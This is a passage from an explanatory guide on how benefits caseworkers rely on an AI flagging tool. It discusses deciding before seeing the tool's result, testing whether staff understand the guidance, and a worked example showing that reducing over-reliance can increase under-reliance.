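*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) puts typical accuracy with counts at 20% to 50%, depending on the task, and notes that much of the variation between people and situations remains unexplained. It also reports that training and diagrams help people even when the figures are percentages. An agency with a spare half hour could reasonably use it to draw the table of 1,000 claims on a whiteboard.

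### Whether to decide before seeing the result

A caseworker who has already written "proper" may be less easily swayed by a flag. *To Trust or to Think* tested this idea with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

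When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who faced one of the three obstacles. But across all the meals, the two groups chose the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%), so the obstacles must have caused about as many mistakes when the AI was right as they prevented when it was wrong. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were accurate roughly 72% of the time without an obstacle and 67% with one. The three obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than a short wait.

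Professionals reacted similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not increase the total time taken. The paper also describes two earlier experiments with lay people. One found a marginal gain in accuracy from deciding first, and the other found no difference.

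Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion may not help if the system then explains why its choice is better than the user's. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants who decided first and then read such an explanation over-relied on the AI about as much as those who saw its suggestion with an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that arguments against a person's own answer are especially persuasive.

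Deciding first seems mainly to make people stick to their own answer. This helps if the person is right more often than the system when they disagree. Seven in ten of the benefits tool's flags are wrong, and the caseworker has documents that the tool never had, so her own finding is probably better. The instruction to decide first therefore belongs on this page, but it might make a radiologist do worse if her AI is better than she is.

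The agency would also have to change how it hands out work. A caseworker who is given only flagged claims knows the tool's result before she opens the first file. The agency could mix in some unflagged claims and hide the flags until she has recorded her finding. If it added 45 unflagged claims to every 135 flagged ones, she would have a third more files to read, and very few of the added claims would be improper, but the agency would have a continuous check on what the tool misses.

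### Testing whether caseworkers understand the page

Fogliato and colleagues gave their radiologists ten questions about the task and the AI's output, and made them correct their answers until all were right. That is a sensible way to prepare people for a task. To test a guide, the agency needs to know what they answered the first time. It might ask:

- The tool has flagged a claim. Is the claim more likely to be proper or improper? (Proper)
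- The tool has not flagged a claim. Can it still be improper? (Yes)
- Another office has far fewer improper claims. Would a larger or smaller share of its flags be right? (Smaller)
- A colleague refuses a claim and gives the flag as her reason. What is missing? (A reason that doesn't depend on the tool)

The agency should also put the same questions to caseworkers who have not seen the guide. If nearly all of them already know that an unflagged claim can be improper, the guide can leave that point out. If most people who have read the guide still get a question wrong, the agency should rewrite the part of the guide that covers it before trying anything more expensive.

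Good answers are necessary but not enough. All the students in Skitka's flight simulation remembered that their instruments were accurate, but most still followed directions that the instruments contradicted.

### Testing what caseworkers decide

Caseworkers next practice on old claims whose true status the agency knows, including some the tool got wrong. The CSG Justice Center recommends that staff complete at least four or five practice cases, with feedback, before they fill in risk assessments on real people. That may be enough to learn a form, but if one case in four contains an error, five cases would show how a caseworker handles only one or two wrong results.

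*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers a better model. It randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of four kinds of AI support. Everyone practised with feedback, then took a test without feedback. The agency could likewise randomly assign caseworkers to get the guide or not, and withhold feedback during the test so that they don't learn from the test itself. A third group without the tool would show how well caseworkers do on their own. The wrong results should be real mistakes the tool has made, both false flags and missed claims, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

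The agency could also use the stricter measure of reliance from the first section, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts, and record each caseworker's decision before she sees the tool's result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that first decisions let researchers estimate how well people could have done by making the best possible use of their own information and the AI's. But deciding first changes how much people rely on the advice, so an agency whose staff don't normally do this would be testing a different way of working.

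The agency should not measure only how often caseworkers agree with the tool. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and whose users follow two-thirds of its recommendations. All their decisions are correct if they reject only the incorrect recommendations, but only a third are if they reject only correct ones.

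### A guide that reduced over-reliance and made decisions worse

Suppose a different tool recommends paying or refusing each claim, and each caseworker in the test decides 40 old claims. The recommendation is right for 30 and wrong for 10. The table gives made-up averages.

| | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 30 | 28 | 21 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 10 | 9 | 5 |
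| Correct decisions, of 40 | 29 | 26 |

Because each decision is yes or no, a caseworker who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. There were therefore 28 + 1 = 29 correct decisions without the guide and 21 + 5 = 26 with it. The guide prevented four errors by reducing over-reliance from 90% of the wrong recommendations to 50%, which an agency could report as a success. But it also caused seven errors by raising under-reliance from 7% of the right recommendations to 30%.

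Real interventions can involve the same trade-off. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

Caseworkers with the guide were somewhat better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Without it, they accepted 93% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, a gap of only 3 percentage points. With the guide, the gap was 20 points. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* uses two measures from signal detection theory to separate this ability from a person's general willingness to accept recommendations. In this example, the measure of ability, d′, rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, where 0 means that someone can't tell the difference at all. But the guide also made caseworkers far too reluctant to accept recommendations.

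Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got 30 claims right, more than either group did. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, since it is merely compliance. They have a point, but the agency still needs to know that its staff, with or without the guide, would have decided more claims correctly by complying.

The result also depends on how often the tool is right. If caseworkers accept right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as in the table, the guide improves decisions whenever fewer than about 63% of the recommendations are right:

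0.40 × (1 − p) > 0.23 × p, so p < 0.63

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, 0.40 is the fall in the share of wrong recommendations accepted, and 0.23 is the fall for right ones. If the agency had made half of the 40 recommendations wrong to get more data on errors, the guide would have raised the average from about 21 correct decisions to 24. It would have passed the test but made decisions worse at work. An agency can include extra errors, but it has to recalculate the result for the share of errors that staff encounter at work. The recalculated result is still approximate, because people who see many errors may start to trust the tool less.

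The same change in behaviour would be a large improvement for the flags in the first section, only 30% of which are right. If caseworkers started out treating a flag as a recommendation to refuse, the change would raise the number of correct decisions on 135 flagged claims from about 47 to about 76.

The comparison so far treats every error as equally harmful. The guide in the table would be worth keeping if accepting a wrong recommendation did more than 1.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (seven divided by four). The agency should choose this weight before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that makes its guide look good.

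If the guide fails, the rejected recommendations may show why. For example, most of the seven extra errors might concern people with irregular earnings, because caseworkers read that the tool is often wrong about them and stopped checking their payslips. The agency could then move the payslip instruction to the start of that item and test the page again.

Such tests need more caseworkers to detect smaller differences. If caseworkers' scores typically differ from the average by about four correct decisions, 28 caseworkers in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of three between the groups' average scores. To detect a difference of one, the agency would need about 250 in each group. Few agencies could spare that many caseworkers, so agencies that use the same tool would have to run the test together.
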